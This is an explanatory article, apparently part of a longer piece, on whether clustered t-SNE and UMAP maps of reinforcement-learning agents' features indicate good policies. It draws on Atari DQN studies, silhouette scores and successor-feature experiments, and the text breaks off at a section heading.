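# Do clustered or coloured maps of learned features show that a reinforcement-learning agent has a good policy?

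## How an agent's features become a coloured map

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many agents are deep neural networks that take in an image and choose an action. In between, the network computes long lists of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. To study these numbers, researchers often reduce them to two dimensions, plot one dot per situation and colour the dots. How strongly clusters of one colour support the conclusion that the agent has learned its task well depends on what the numbers are and how the map is made.

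### A maze with four cells

Take a square of four cells with a wall between the upper two:

```
A | D
B   C
```

Cells A and D touch, but the agent can only get from one to the other through B and C. The cell where the agent stands is the *state*. In each state the agent has two *actions*: onward, towards D, or back, towards A. If it goes back from A, it hits the wall and stays in A. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, which is 1 for arriving in D, where the run ends, and 0 otherwise.

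A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. "Always onward" is one policy, and tossing a coin in every cell is another. What separates them is the *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones shrunk by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a policy that always goes onward from A earns a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.81. The coin-tossing policy also reaches D eventually, but it usually takes more steps, so its average return from A is 0.43.

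The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the always-onward policy, Q(A, onward) is 0.81 and Q(A, back) is 0.73, because the bump adds one step of discounting. An agent that picks the action with the highest value is *greedy*. Acting greedily on a policy's exact action values gives a policy at least as good as the original, and sometimes much better. The coin-tosser's action values are higher for onward than for back in every cell, so an agent acting greedily on them would walk straight to D.

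### Where the features sit

A small table of action values is enough for four cells, but an agent that sees images cannot keep a row for every possible image, so a network computes the values instead. The best-known early example is the deep Q-network in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which computes one value per action from screen pixels. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the usual layout in two parts. An encoder turns the observation into a vector of *features*, also called the agent's representation, and a second network, the *readout*, turns that vector into either values or actions.

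Real networks have many layers, so the analyst partly decides where the features end and the readout begins. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent, trained on small mazes, with several vectors that could count as the features. An image of 84 by 84 pixels passes through four convolutional layers, which produce a vector h. Scaling h to length 1 gives a vector φ of 256 numbers. A further network combines h with a task vector w and outputs another vector of 256 numbers, ψ, for each available action. The action value is the dot product of ψ and w (multiply entry by entry, then add up). The agent takes the action with the highest value, except that with a small probability ε it takes a random one.

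So h, φ and ψ all count as the agent's "features", and a map of one can look different from a map of another. Even with ψ, the closest of the three to behaviour, the agent must still multiply by w and compare the results across actions to choose one.

### The successor representation

Successor features, written ψ, developed from a table called the *successor representation* (SR). In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) argued that two states should have similar representations to the extent that similar states follow them. The SR applies this idea by recording, for each pair of states s and s′, how often an agent that starts in s is expected to be in s′, with later visits discounted.

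Computing it takes a matrix T whose entry T(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. That probability depends on the environment and also on the policy, since the policy decides which moves the agent makes. The entries of T² are the probabilities for two steps, those of T³ for three, and so on. Discounting and adding them all up gives a geometric series, which Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, writes out in two lines:

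SR = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the agent's initial visit. For the horseshoe maze, where the run ends at D, the row for a start in A is as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always onward | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Coin toss | 3.38 | 1.91 | 0.86 | 0.39 |

The 3.38 means that the coin-tosser's visits to A, counting the first, add up to 3.38 after discounting. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman read the table by row and by column in their 2014 paper on the brain's maps of space, *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. A row describes where the agent will go from one state, and a column describes one destination, with high numbers for the states that tend to lead there. Multiplying the table by the list of rewards gives the value of every state.

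Both rows in the table are exact and orderly. They differ because the policies differ, so an SR is well defined only for a stated policy. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger example, a maze in which the agent stands some way from its goal. Under a random policy, the entry is 5.97 for a cell right beside the agent and 0.16 for a cell on the way to the goal. Under the optimal policy, the entry for that cell on the route rises to 0.66, and the entries for cells off the route drop to exactly 0.

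Walls also affect the SR. Stachenfeld and colleagues used the straight-line distance between two states' SR vectors to represent how far apart the places seem. When they divided a simulated enclosure with a barrier, this distance between points on either side grew as the barrier became harder to cross. Likewise, A and D in the horseshoe are on opposite sides of a wall but are not close together in the SR.

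Some papers count from the present step, as above, and others from the next, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Carvalho and colleagues count from the next step and write the table as T(I − γT)⁻¹. Multiplying their table by γ and adding 1 to each diagonal entry gives the version above. Within a row, both versions therefore rank all states except the starting state in the same order, but the starting state's position can change.

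An agent can learn the table without being given T. After each step from s to s′, it moves the row for s slightly towards the sum of the visit it has just observed and γ times the row for s′. This is temporal-difference learning, which many agents also use to learn values.

### Successor features

A table with a row and a column for every state is hopeless for images. In 2017 Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the count of visited states with a running total of features. Suppose the reward for a step is φ·w, where φ is a vector describing the step and w is the *task vector*, the weights that say how much each feature is worth. Then, for a start in s with action a:

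Q(s,a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

Since w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum:

Q(s,a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s,a)·w

The vector ψ(s,a) holds the *successor features* (SFs). Its i-th entry is the discounted total of feature i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If φ has one entry per state, with a 1 for the state just entered and 0 elsewhere, the SFs are the same as the SR. Barreto and colleagues point out that the assumption about rewards doesn't rule out any reward function, because one of the features could be the reward itself.

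Two features are enough for the horseshoe. Let the first be 1 when a step ends in D, and the second be 1 when a step ends in the left-hand column, in A or B. For the always-onward policy:

- ψ(A, onward) = (0.81, 1.00)
- ψ(A, back) = (0.73, 1.90)

When only D matters, w is (1, 0). The action values are 0.81 for going onward and 0.73 for going back, so the greedy agent goes onward. If every step that ends on the left also earns half a point, w becomes (1, 0.5), the values become 1.31 and 1.68, and the agent goes back. ψ is unchanged, so a map of it would look the same in both cases.

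### Making the map

1. Run the agent and record the states it meets. Somebody has to decide which policy does the walking. An agent that heads straight for its goal leaves most of a maze unvisited, and unvisited states get no dots. With a simulator, the analyst can instead put the agent in every cell in turn, which gives a fuller picture, though of places the agent may never go.

2. Choose a layer, and store its activations (the numbers it puts out) for every recorded observation. For successor features this also means choosing an action, since each action has its own ψ. Chua and colleagues printed the maps for "forward" in their main text and put those for the other actions in an appendix. There they also set the untrained network beside the trained one. That comparison matters, because a network with random weights can already send similar images to similar vectors.

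3. Project the vectors onto a plane. The usual tools are t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that try to keep neighbouring points together; Chua and colleagues used UMAP. The analyst picks the method and its settings, and 256 numbers per state become two.

4. Colour the dots. This step moves nothing. It only decides which pattern the eye will find.

5. Choose what to print. A map shows one network at one moment of its training, and the same training run from another random start produces another network.

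In *position colouring*, which Chua and colleagues call geospatial colour mapping, each dot takes the colour of the place where the agent stood. For a 3D environment with four rooms, they used red, green, blue and yellow, one for each room. If dots of the same colour lie together on the map, places that are near each other have similar features. Colouring by action shows whether states that call for the same action lie together, and colouring by time shows whether moments from the same stage of a run do.

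Maps coloured by value are easy to misread because the values are normally the network's own estimates, which can be wrong. A smooth gradient from low to high on such a map shows that the features line up with the estimates the network computes from them, which is almost guaranteed when the features come from the layer just before the readout. Colouring by the return the agent actually collected compares the features with measured results instead.

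### Putting a number on clusters

"Well clustered" is a judgement by eye unless someone measures it. A common measure is the *silhouette score*, from Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*. It needs a division of the points into clusters and a distance between every pair of points. For a point i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Work out its average distance to each of the other clusters too, and let b be the smallest of these. Then

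s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, a score of 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative score suggests it is in the wrong cluster. Papers usually report the average over all points.

The formula can be applied to clusters from any source, whether they are the output of a clustering algorithm or labels such as "room 1" and "room 2". The distances can come from the original 256 dimensions or from the flattened picture, so scores with the same name can measure different things. Rousseeuw cautions that clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user asks for, whatever the data look like, and that a high average can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, seven identical points and one far-off outlier average 0.88.

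Even without outliers, the score can be misleadingly high. If points are spaced evenly along a straight line and the line is cut in the middle, the two halves average about 0.62. An agent whose features vary smoothly along a corridor could therefore get that score without having any clusters.

### Three claims a map may have to carry

The modest claim is that the features are *organised*, meaning that states alike in some named respect, such as position, have similar vectors. A map gives direct evidence about this, subject to the choices above. Echchahed and Castro list more reliable checks, such as finding each state's nearest neighbours using the full feature vectors and measuring how far the true states are from each other.

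A stronger claim is that the features *hold what the task needs*. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple predictor trained on the frozen network's features to recover information such as the reward or the action an expert would take. If the probe succeeds, the information is available to a readout, but the agent's own readout may not use it.

People usually care about whether the agent acts well, and return measures this. Echchahed and Castro call return the most common way to judge features, but a slow one that requires many training runs because results vary so much between them. Chua and colleagues warn, when presenting their own maps, that clustered features "do not automatically equate to successful policy development".

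The horseshoe maze shows that the quality of an agent's map need not match the quality of its policy. An agent with perfect features, one distinct vector per cell, will have a tidy map, but if its readout has the sign of the reward flipped, it will stay in A bumping into the wall forever. If a network instead sends all four cells to the same point, the map is a single dot. The agent will still walk to D every time and earn the highest return the maze allows if its readout happens to rank onward highest.

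## What maps of game-playing and robot agents were taken to show

The researchers who first mapped agents' features mostly studied agents that already played well, to learn why they did, so they rarely had to ask whether a bad agent's map would look different.

### The first Atari maps

The best-known early map is in Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper on the deep Q-network (DQN). They let a trained agent play the arcade game Space Invaders for two hours, recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer for each game state, and used t-SNE to plot the states in two dimensions. They coloured each point by the network's estimate of that state's value.

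Mnih and colleagues expected states that looked alike to lie close together on the map, and they mostly did. They were more interested in states that lay close together despite looking different. For example, some screens from near the end of a level differed in their orange bunkers but lay close together and had similar estimated values, because the bunkers matter little by then. They took this as a sign that the network had learned features that support good behaviour.

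A second map added states from half an hour of human play. The human's states and the agent's states formed similar structures, so Mnih and colleagues concluded that the features also work for states that another player reaches. That conclusion is about the features and would hold whichever of the two played better. The evidence that the agent played well came from its scores. Mnih and colleagues did not compare either map with one from an untrained network, and the colours on the first map were the network's own value estimates, which were almost certain to fit the layout.

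A year later, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor studied such maps in much more detail in *Graying the black box* (2016). They trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, recorded 120,000 states per game, and ran t-SNE on the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer. They coloured the dots by value estimate, by time, and by quantities they had extracted from the screen themselves, such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen. Then they marked out clusters by hand and looked at the screens in each.

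In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets above the wall. Three of the clusters contained the digging phase. Once the agent entered them, it stayed until it finished the tunnel, and every path from there to the later clusters passed through a single point on the map. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that DQN groups states into a hierarchy and that this explains its success.

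Their own map of Seaquest makes that explanation doubtful. In this game a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The agent scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts, yet its map divided clearly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine was carrying a diver. Surfacing with six divers earns a large bonus, but the agent never collected more than two, and it never explored the bottom of the screen. Its value estimates did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. Its features separated states with a diver from states without one, but the agent used the difference for little more than deciding when to surface.

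Pacman had a similar case on a smaller scale. States in which a bonus box was visible formed a cluster, but the network gave them lower values than other states, although the box is worth 100 points. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping, a step in DQN training that limits every reward to between −1 and 1, so the box counts for no more than an ordinary brick.

### Clusters as skills

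Zahavy and colleagues also described some groups of clusters as *skills*, stretches of behaviour with a clear start and end, such as digging the tunnel. Later that year Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, wrote that this claim, from their own group's earlier work, was "not supported with any quantitative evidence". They replaced the manual work with an automatic procedure:

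1. Describe each state by three numbers: its two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate.
2. Sort the states into 15 to 25 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, altered so that states the agent visits one after another tend to end up together.
3. Count how often the agent moves from each cluster to each other cluster. Every such passage counts as a skill.
4. From these counts and the rewards along the way, work out a value for each cluster, and from the values the best cluster to go to next.

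For each cluster, they then measured how often the agent moved to the best next cluster during a run and correlated this with the run's total reward. The correlation was positive for most clusters. The best moves also resembled those in the agent's highest-scoring runs more than those in its lowest-scoring ones. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) reported the same pattern for Breakout and Pacman in *Visualizing Dynamics*, which they described as work in progress.

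Some of this could be circular, since the rewards in the runs help determine which move counts as best. In an extended version of their paper, Zahavy and colleagues compared high- and low-scoring runs using runs they had held back, and the pattern remained.

To check their result against chance, Baram and colleagues built 10,000 models from randomly assigned clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model on any of their criteria. But random clusters are easy to beat, partly because one criterion was how compact the clusters are, which k-means is designed to improve. Clusters of similar-looking screens would probably beat random ones too, because consecutive frames of a game look alike.

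A more practical test was the "eject button". Baram and colleagues let the agent play new games and stopped a game when its path through the clusters looked more like the low-scoring runs than the high-scoring ones. The games that they did not stop had higher average scores than the full set:

| Game | All games | Games not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 |
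| Pacman | 230 | 241 |

The average rose because the procedure removed games that were going badly, not because the agent played better. Still, the test shows that an agent's path through the clusters can help predict how a game will end. Some of that predictive information may come from the value estimate, one of the three numbers used to form the clusters. The test also compared only games by one agent, so it doesn't show whether agents with clearer clusters play better. Baram and colleagues warn that the skills depend on the clustering, including its artefacts.

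### Maps of agents that fail

A test of whether maps can separate good policies from bad ones has to include some bad ones. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, using a simulated drone that earns reward by collecting cubes. The drone's network receives a camera image and chooses between left, forward and right. The researchers trained one policy that almost always collected every cube, another so briefly that it learned nothing, and a third that never went left. They made a t-SNE map for each policy, without saying which layer they used, and tinted each image by the action the drone took.

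Images of the same colour mostly clustered together on the good policy's map but were scattered across the barely trained policy's map. The third map had no green, the colour for left.

The maps clearly differ, but mainly in their colours, which show the actions the policy chose. The barely trained policy chose each action about equally often whatever the camera saw, so its colours would have been mixed even on a map of perfectly organised features. A drone that always flew forward would have a single-coloured map, yet it would miss most of the cubes. The missing left turns were a real fault, which Luo and colleagues traced to training updates that were too large, but counting the actions would also have revealed it.

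McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, drew a stronger conclusion from a simulated robot arm, calling well-organised features "a prerequisite to learning good action-selection". Their agents had to pick up an object from a tray. Some learned directly from camera images, while others received short codes from an autoencoder, a separate network already trained to compress such images and rebuild them. In one task the object always lay in the same place, and in the other its place and angle changed with every attempt.

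To make the maps, the researchers took 64 numbers from the layer before the readout and reduced them to three with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. They coloured each point by reward.

| Input | Object | Map | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Same place | Became tidier between attempts 5,000 and 10,000 | About 20% by attempt 10,000 |
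| Codes | Same place | Tidy before training began | Nearly all by attempt 10,000 |
| Images | Random place | Shrank to a single point by attempt 5,000 | No real progress |
| Codes | Random place | Tidy before training began, slightly noisier | Nearly 40% |

The first row fits the idea that tidy features are a prerequisite for success, because the map became tidier at about the time the agent began to succeed. But the same training updates change both the features and the policy, so the timing doesn't show which depends on the other. The agents that received codes learned much faster, but they also had a different type of network and a head start from the 10,000 images used to train the autoencoder, so tidiness may not be the reason.

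Even with random weights and no learned policy, a network that received codes had a map about as organised as those of trained agents. McInroe and colleagues found this with four different ways of setting the random weights. The two rows for codes also have similar maps but very different success rates. So organised features are not enough for a good policy, whatever they contribute to learning.

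The choice of colour helps explain why the untrained map was so tidy. Until the arm picks up the object, the reward is a small negative number that approaches zero as the gripper gets closer. Colouring by reward is therefore much like colouring by the gripper's distance from the object. An autoencoder must record the gripper's position to rebuild the image, so its codes can vary with this distance without any information about the task.

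The single point in the third row, however, does reveal a serious problem. PCA keeps the directions of greatest variation, so if all the points coincide, the full feature vectors must be nearly identical. The policy then responds the same way to every image, which can't work well when the object keeps moving. In the horseshoe maze the same collapse did no harm, because one action was right everywhere. McInroe and colleagues suggest that poor initial features caused the collapse, but they didn't test this by giving the same network better features at the start.

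### Tidier clusters and higher scores

Tidier maps and better performance went together in *CRC-RL* (Jain, Majumder and colleagues, 2023). CRC-RL extends CURL, a method that trains an agent's encoder to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. It adds two objectives. The encoder's features must contain enough information to rebuild the image, and another network must be able to predict the original image's features from those of an altered copy.

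The researchers drew t-SNE maps of the encoder's features after 49,000 training steps for both methods on three simulated control tasks. Actions in these tasks are continuous, so the researchers sorted the actions into five groups with k-means and gave each group a colour. They described CRC-RL's clusters as "more pristine", with fewer outliers, and concluded that its features correspond more closely to the agent's actions.

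After 100,000 steps, CRC-RL also earned higher returns than CURL on all six tasks in the main comparison. The gain ranged from 3% for spinning an object with a finger (793 against 767) to 40% for swinging up a pole on a cart (813 against 582).

This is some evidence that cleaner clusters accompany better learning, but it comes from only two methods, and Jain and colleagues judged the clusters by eye. The new objectives could have improved the clusters and the returns separately. The pole task result is also hard to explain, because the task has the largest gain of the six, but the researchers report that it does not benefit from CRC-RL in a separate test of the method's parts.

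A more basic limit of colouring by action is that the agent computes its actions from these features, so states with similar features will often get similar actions, whether or not those actions are good. An agent that consistently pushed the cart the wrong way could still have very clean clusters.

### Similar meaning or similar pixels?

These interpretations all depend on clusters reflecting something the agent has learned about its task. In Atari games, clusters might instead reflect what is on the screen. In Breakout, the background never changes and the bricks are always in the same places, so two moments at the same stage of the game with the ball in the same spot have nearly identical pixels. A network could group them together without having learned anything about tunnels.

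Some of the clusters in *Graying the black box* do seem to group states by appearance. In Seaquest, one contained states in which the submarine appears in black and white, and two others contained states in which the oxygen bar flickers. But Zahavy and colleagues argue that the features follow the dynamics of the game as well as the pixels, citing a bug in Breakout that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The states after this happens formed their own cluster, with values as high as those after a finished tunnel. The high values are stronger evidence than the separate cluster, since a ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks unusual, which could explain why those states were grouped together.

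Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) set out to separate the two explanations in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*. They use "semantic clustering" to mean grouping inputs by what they mean rather than how they look. In their conference slides, they list Atari's fixed scenes, the instability of t-SNE and the amount of manual labelling as limitations of earlier work.

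They therefore turned to Procgen, a collection of games that automatically generate new levels with different layouts and backgrounds. A character can make the same jump in front of very different scenery. If the network still groups those jumps together, similar pixels are much less likely to be the reason.

The 2024 version of *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* reports the result of this harder test. The agent was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. Unlike the familiar maps, the t-SNE map of this agent's features reportedly had no clear clusters.

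They then added a module to the agent. One part learns to reduce the features to two dimensions, and another assigns each point to a cluster. Both parts learn while the agent trains, whereas t-SNE is run from scratch on a stored set of states after training. With the module, the maps did have distinct clusters, and many of these corresponded to recognisable behaviour. In one example from the slides, the character makes small jumps and touches a mushroom.

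Zhang and colleagues present the module as a way to reveal existing groups, but it may also create some of them, because a module that learns to form clusters will tend to produce maps with clusters. Either way, the scenes are varied, so the groups are harder to explain by similar pixels alone. The main weakness of the Atari maps was that similar pixels could explain their groups.

Returns matter more than maps for judging policies. Zhang and colleagues found that agents with the module earned about the same returns as agents trained with ordinary PPO, although their maps were much clearer. Someone ranking the agents by the tidiness of their maps would have wrongly expected the agents with the module to perform better.

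### What the maps are good for

Maps have been most useful for finding things to investigate. When Zahavy and colleagues coloured the Breakout map by time, they noticed that the agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left. It was stuck, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks. They also saw that the first states of each game formed tight clusters with wrong value estimates. DQN takes in several frames at once and fills the gaps at the start of a game with blank ones, so they suggested repeating the first real frame instead and testing whether that helps. In both cases the map gave researchers a specific suspicion they could check by watching or retraining the agent.

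To conclude from a map that the agent has learned well, researchers need other maps to compare it with:

- **An untrained network with the same inputs.** McInroe and colleagues included one, and it changed the meaning of their other maps. Zhang and colleagues also made a comparison with an untrained model.
- **The raw images, projected in the same way.** If the same clusters appear, the network may only be passing on similarities between the pictures.
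- **An agent that trained for just as long but performs badly.** The drone policy that had learned nothing had also hardly trained, so its map can't separate the effect of training from the effect of success.
- **Several training runs of each kind, with the return of every agent on a map.** Two runs of the same method can differ too.

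## Successor-feature maps set beside the returns of the same agents

In October 2024, Chua and colleagues published maps of six agents that learn successor features (SFs), along with the agents' returns in the same mazes. Some of the agents learned badly, and the researchers mapped each one before and after training. Most earlier studies of maps lacked at least one of these comparisons. Chua and colleagues warn in the captions that clusters do not guarantee a successful policy, and readers can test that warning against the returns.

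### Features that are the same everywhere

The most direct way to learn SFs from images can fail completely. After each step from state s to state s′, the usual rule adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

L = ½ ‖φ(s′) + γψ(s′,a′) − ψ(s,a)‖²

Here a is the action the agent took, and a′ is the action its policy takes next. The loss is zero when the SFs at one step equal the features just observed plus γ times the SFs at the next step, as the definition of SFs requires.

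The trouble starts when the network has to learn φ at the same time as ψ. Suppose φ is the same vector c₁ in every state, and ψ is the same vector c₂. The loss becomes ½‖c₁ + γc₂ − c₂‖², which is zero whenever

c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂

For example, with single-number features and γ = 0.9, the loss is zero if φ is 1 everywhere and ψ is 10 everywhere, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. These are even correct SFs, since the discounted total of an endless run of 1s is 10. But φ no longer contains any information about the states, a problem called *representation collapse*. Every action value ψ·w is the same, so a greedy agent has no basis for choosing between actions. Scaling φ to length 1 stops it from shrinking to zero, but not from being the same everywhere.

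The algebra shows that training can end in collapse, not that it will. Chua and colleagues therefore trained one agent with the usual rule and another with their own method, on a single task in a grid maze with two rooms. The agent with the usual rule performed worse, and three measurements pointed to collapse:

- Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average over pairs of SF vectors approached 1 during training.
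- The silhouette score was lower than for the other agent, so the clusters were less distinct.
- The Davies–Bouldin score was higher, which also means poorer clusters. For each pair of clusters, this score adds the average distances of the points from their own cluster's centre and divides the sum by the distance between the two centres. It then averages each cluster's worst ratio.

In this case a lack of clusters and a failing policy did occur together, for a reason that follows from the algebra. Cosine similarity is the most direct evidence of the three, because it can be calculated without drawing a map or dividing the features into clusters. But it doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, so a value of 1 would not by itself prove that they were identical.

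### Six agents

The researchers' own method, which they call Simple SF, replaces the usual loss with two others. One trains the task vector w to predict the reward r from φ:

½ (r − φ(s′)·w)²

The other trains ψ, and the encoder that produces φ, to give accurate action values:

½ (r + γ maxₐ′ ψ(s′,a′)·w − ψ(s,a)·w)²

Constant features can't bring these losses to zero, because the reward varies between states. The first loss changes only w. If it also changed φ, training could lead to another shortcut, in which φ shrinks to zero and the network still predicts most rewards correctly because most steps in a maze earn nothing. When Chua and colleagues let this loss change φ, the agent learned less well in a 3D maze.

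The other five agents avoid collapse in different ways, or try to:

- The orthogonality agent has an extra loss, which is low when consecutive observations have similar φ and randomly chosen pairs of observations have φ at right angles.
- The reconstruction agent must also predict the next image from φ and the action.
- The random-features agent keeps the φ it had before training and learns only ψ.
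- The pretrained agent learns SFs without any reward from the environment before it starts on the task. Its method is called APS.
- The all-losses agent combines the usual SF loss with both losses from Simple SF.

A seventh agent, a version of DQN, learns action values without SFs and provides a baseline for returns. The researchers searched the same range of learning rates for every agent, which makes it less likely that Simple SF did best because of better tuning.

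In a maze, consecutive observations come from the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the orthogonality agent's extra loss directly favours similar features for nearby places. Colouring the map by position tests for almost the same thing. The loss acts on φ and the maps show ψ, but the network computes both from the same encoder output. A tidy map of this agent may therefore show mainly that training reduced the extra loss, which would be little evidence about its policy.

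### Mazes that change

The agents learned in three main mazes, each with two tasks.

| Maze | Layout | Change between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Center-Wall | 10 × 10 grid, divided by a wall with one gap | The gap moves from bottom to top, and the goal from top left to bottom right |
| Inverted-LWalls | Grid with two L-shaped walls and a single path between them | The goal moves from one side to the other |
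| Four Rooms | Four connected 3D rooms, each with its own textures | Two boxes, worth +1 and −1, swap values |

The grid mazes had a fully observable version, in which the agent received an image of the whole grid, and a partially observable version, in which it saw only part of the grid. In Four Rooms, the agent always saw the scene from its own position.

Every agent went through the first task, the second task, and then both again. Each task lasted one million steps in the grids and five million in Four Rooms. The researchers repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

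The agents trained on past steps stored in a *replay buffer*. In some experiments, Chua and colleagues emptied the buffer whenever the task changed, to imitate a drastic change in the agent's surroundings. In others, they kept its contents, so the agent went on learning from the old task for a while.

### Which agents had clusters

The position-coloured UMAP maps differed most between agents in the fully observable Center-Wall maze, where only the Simple SF and orthogonality agents had clear clusters after training. The researchers attribute the reconstruction agent's poor map to the small differences between images. An image of the whole grid hardly changes when the agent moves by one cell, so a network can reconstruct nearly all of it correctly without recording where the agent is.

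In the partially observable version, some of the agents had clear clusters. In Four Rooms most did, though the random-features agent did not. But clusters are easier to get in Four Rooms because each room has its own textures, so two views of the same room already share visual patterns. The colours on the map mark the four rooms, so a network could separate the colours largely by recognising the walls.

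The fully observable Center-Wall maze is therefore the best place to test the warning. The clusters there are harder to explain by similar pixels, and the agents differ clearly. The orthogonality agent's tidy map also doesn't seem to be an artifact of UMAP, since the agent's features matched an exactly computed successor representation about as well as Simple SF's did.

### What the same agents earned

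In the main text's caption, Chua and colleagues warn that the orthogonality agent's clusters may not lead to effective learning. As evidence, they cite the returns from the experiments in which they emptied the buffer. On their project page, they extend the warning to the reconstruction agent.

Those returns support the warning. Simple SF did best overall, while the agents with constraints on φ, including the orthogonality agent, struggled to learn. The researchers suggest that either the constraints add computation or features that satisfy them don't lead to a good policy. Extra computing time is an unlikely explanation, because every agent had the same number of steps to learn from, regardless of how long each step took.

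When the researchers kept the buffer, the orthogonality agent did much better. It came a close second to Simple SF in the fully observable Center-Wall maze. In the fully observable Inverted-LWalls maze it slightly beat Simple SF, which was about level with DQN. In both mazes it had trouble finding a good policy at first, then performed well in the later tasks.

For the fully observable Center-Wall maze, the maps and returns compare as follows.

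| Agent | Clear clusters | Returns, buffer emptied | Returns, buffer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SF | Yes | As good as any, or better | Best |
| Orthogonality | Yes | Struggled | Close second |
| Reconstruction | No | Struggled | Lower |
| Random features | No | Struggled | Lower |
| Pretrained | No | Struggled | Lower |
| All losses | No | Unstable | Not reported |

When the buffer was kept, the two agents with clear clusters also had the two highest returns. With five agents, this would happen one time in ten if clustering were unrelated to returns, so it is weak evidence that clear clusters go with higher returns. It also fits one caption's remark that clear clustering "typically correlates with improved performance", though Chua and colleagues don't quantify this correlation.

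When the buffer was emptied, the maps were a poorer guide to how well the agents learned. Simple SF and the orthogonality agent both had tidy maps, but only Simple SF learned well.

### Slow learning or a bad policy?

The returns the caption refers to are totals over all of training, so a low total can reflect either slow learning or a poor final policy. Suppose two agents each play 1,000 rounds and earn 1 point for every success. One succeeds in every round from round 101 onwards, and the other from round 601. Their totals are 900 and 400, but by the end their policies are equally good. A map made after training describes the agent at the end, so it is fairer to compare the map with the agent's returns at that point.

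The maps and the low returns may also come from different training runs. The researchers don't state whether they emptied the buffer for the agents they mapped, but according to their list of settings, they didn't for Simple SF. If they also didn't empty it for the other mapped agents, the orthogonality agent that produced the tidy map in Center-Wall finished a close second. The caption would then compare that map with the returns of differently trained agents.

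The difference between the two sets of experiments does show that the orthogonality agent was sensitive to sudden change. The two procedures are identical until the first change of task, because until then the buffer holds no old experience to empty. After a change, they differ only until new experience has replaced the old. The buffer in the Simple SF settings holds 100,000 steps, so this happens within the first tenth of a million-step task. If the orthogonality agent's buffer was the same size, losing the old experience slightly earlier was enough to take the agent from a close second place to struggling.

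One possible reason is that this agent's extra loss compares observations drawn from the buffer. Just after the researchers empty it, those observations come from only a few recent runs. Chua and colleagues did not test this explanation.

With the buffer emptied, the all-losses agent's learning was unstable in both grid mazes. In Four Rooms it still learned an effective policy, but took longer than Simple SF.

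The experiments suggest that an agent with tidy features may have learned slowly, or may learn poorly after its environment changes. This is a narrower warning than the captions might suggest, because none of the agents clearly combines a tidy map with a policy that stayed bad to the end of training.

### Slippery floors

The closest to such a case is a variant of Four Rooms with two slippery rooms, where a random action sometimes replaces the agent's choice. When the probability of replacement was 0.3 or more, every SF agent except Simple SF failed to learn the second task effectively. Most of these agents had clear clusters in the ordinary Four Rooms, but Chua and colleagues published no maps for the slippery version, so the agents that failed may not have had clusters there.

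The slippery rooms also exposed limits in Simple SF. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) made all four rooms slippery and let the probability of a slip drift between 0 and 0.45 during training. They compared the agents' returns and how many steps each needed to reach a set level of performance.

Simple SF improved with six or nine extra copies of the weights that produce its successor features. These copies change more slowly than the working weights and pull them back towards earlier values, which makes the agent less likely to lose what it has learned. Returns measured throughout training can show whether features stay useful as the environment changes, which a map from one moment of training can't.

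## What t-SNE, UMAP and colour do to the features

Most of the maps in the studies above came from t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods reduce hundreds of numbers per state to two, so they cannot preserve most of the distances between the original vectors. The distances they do preserve determine what we can infer from a cluster on the map.

### How t-SNE places the points

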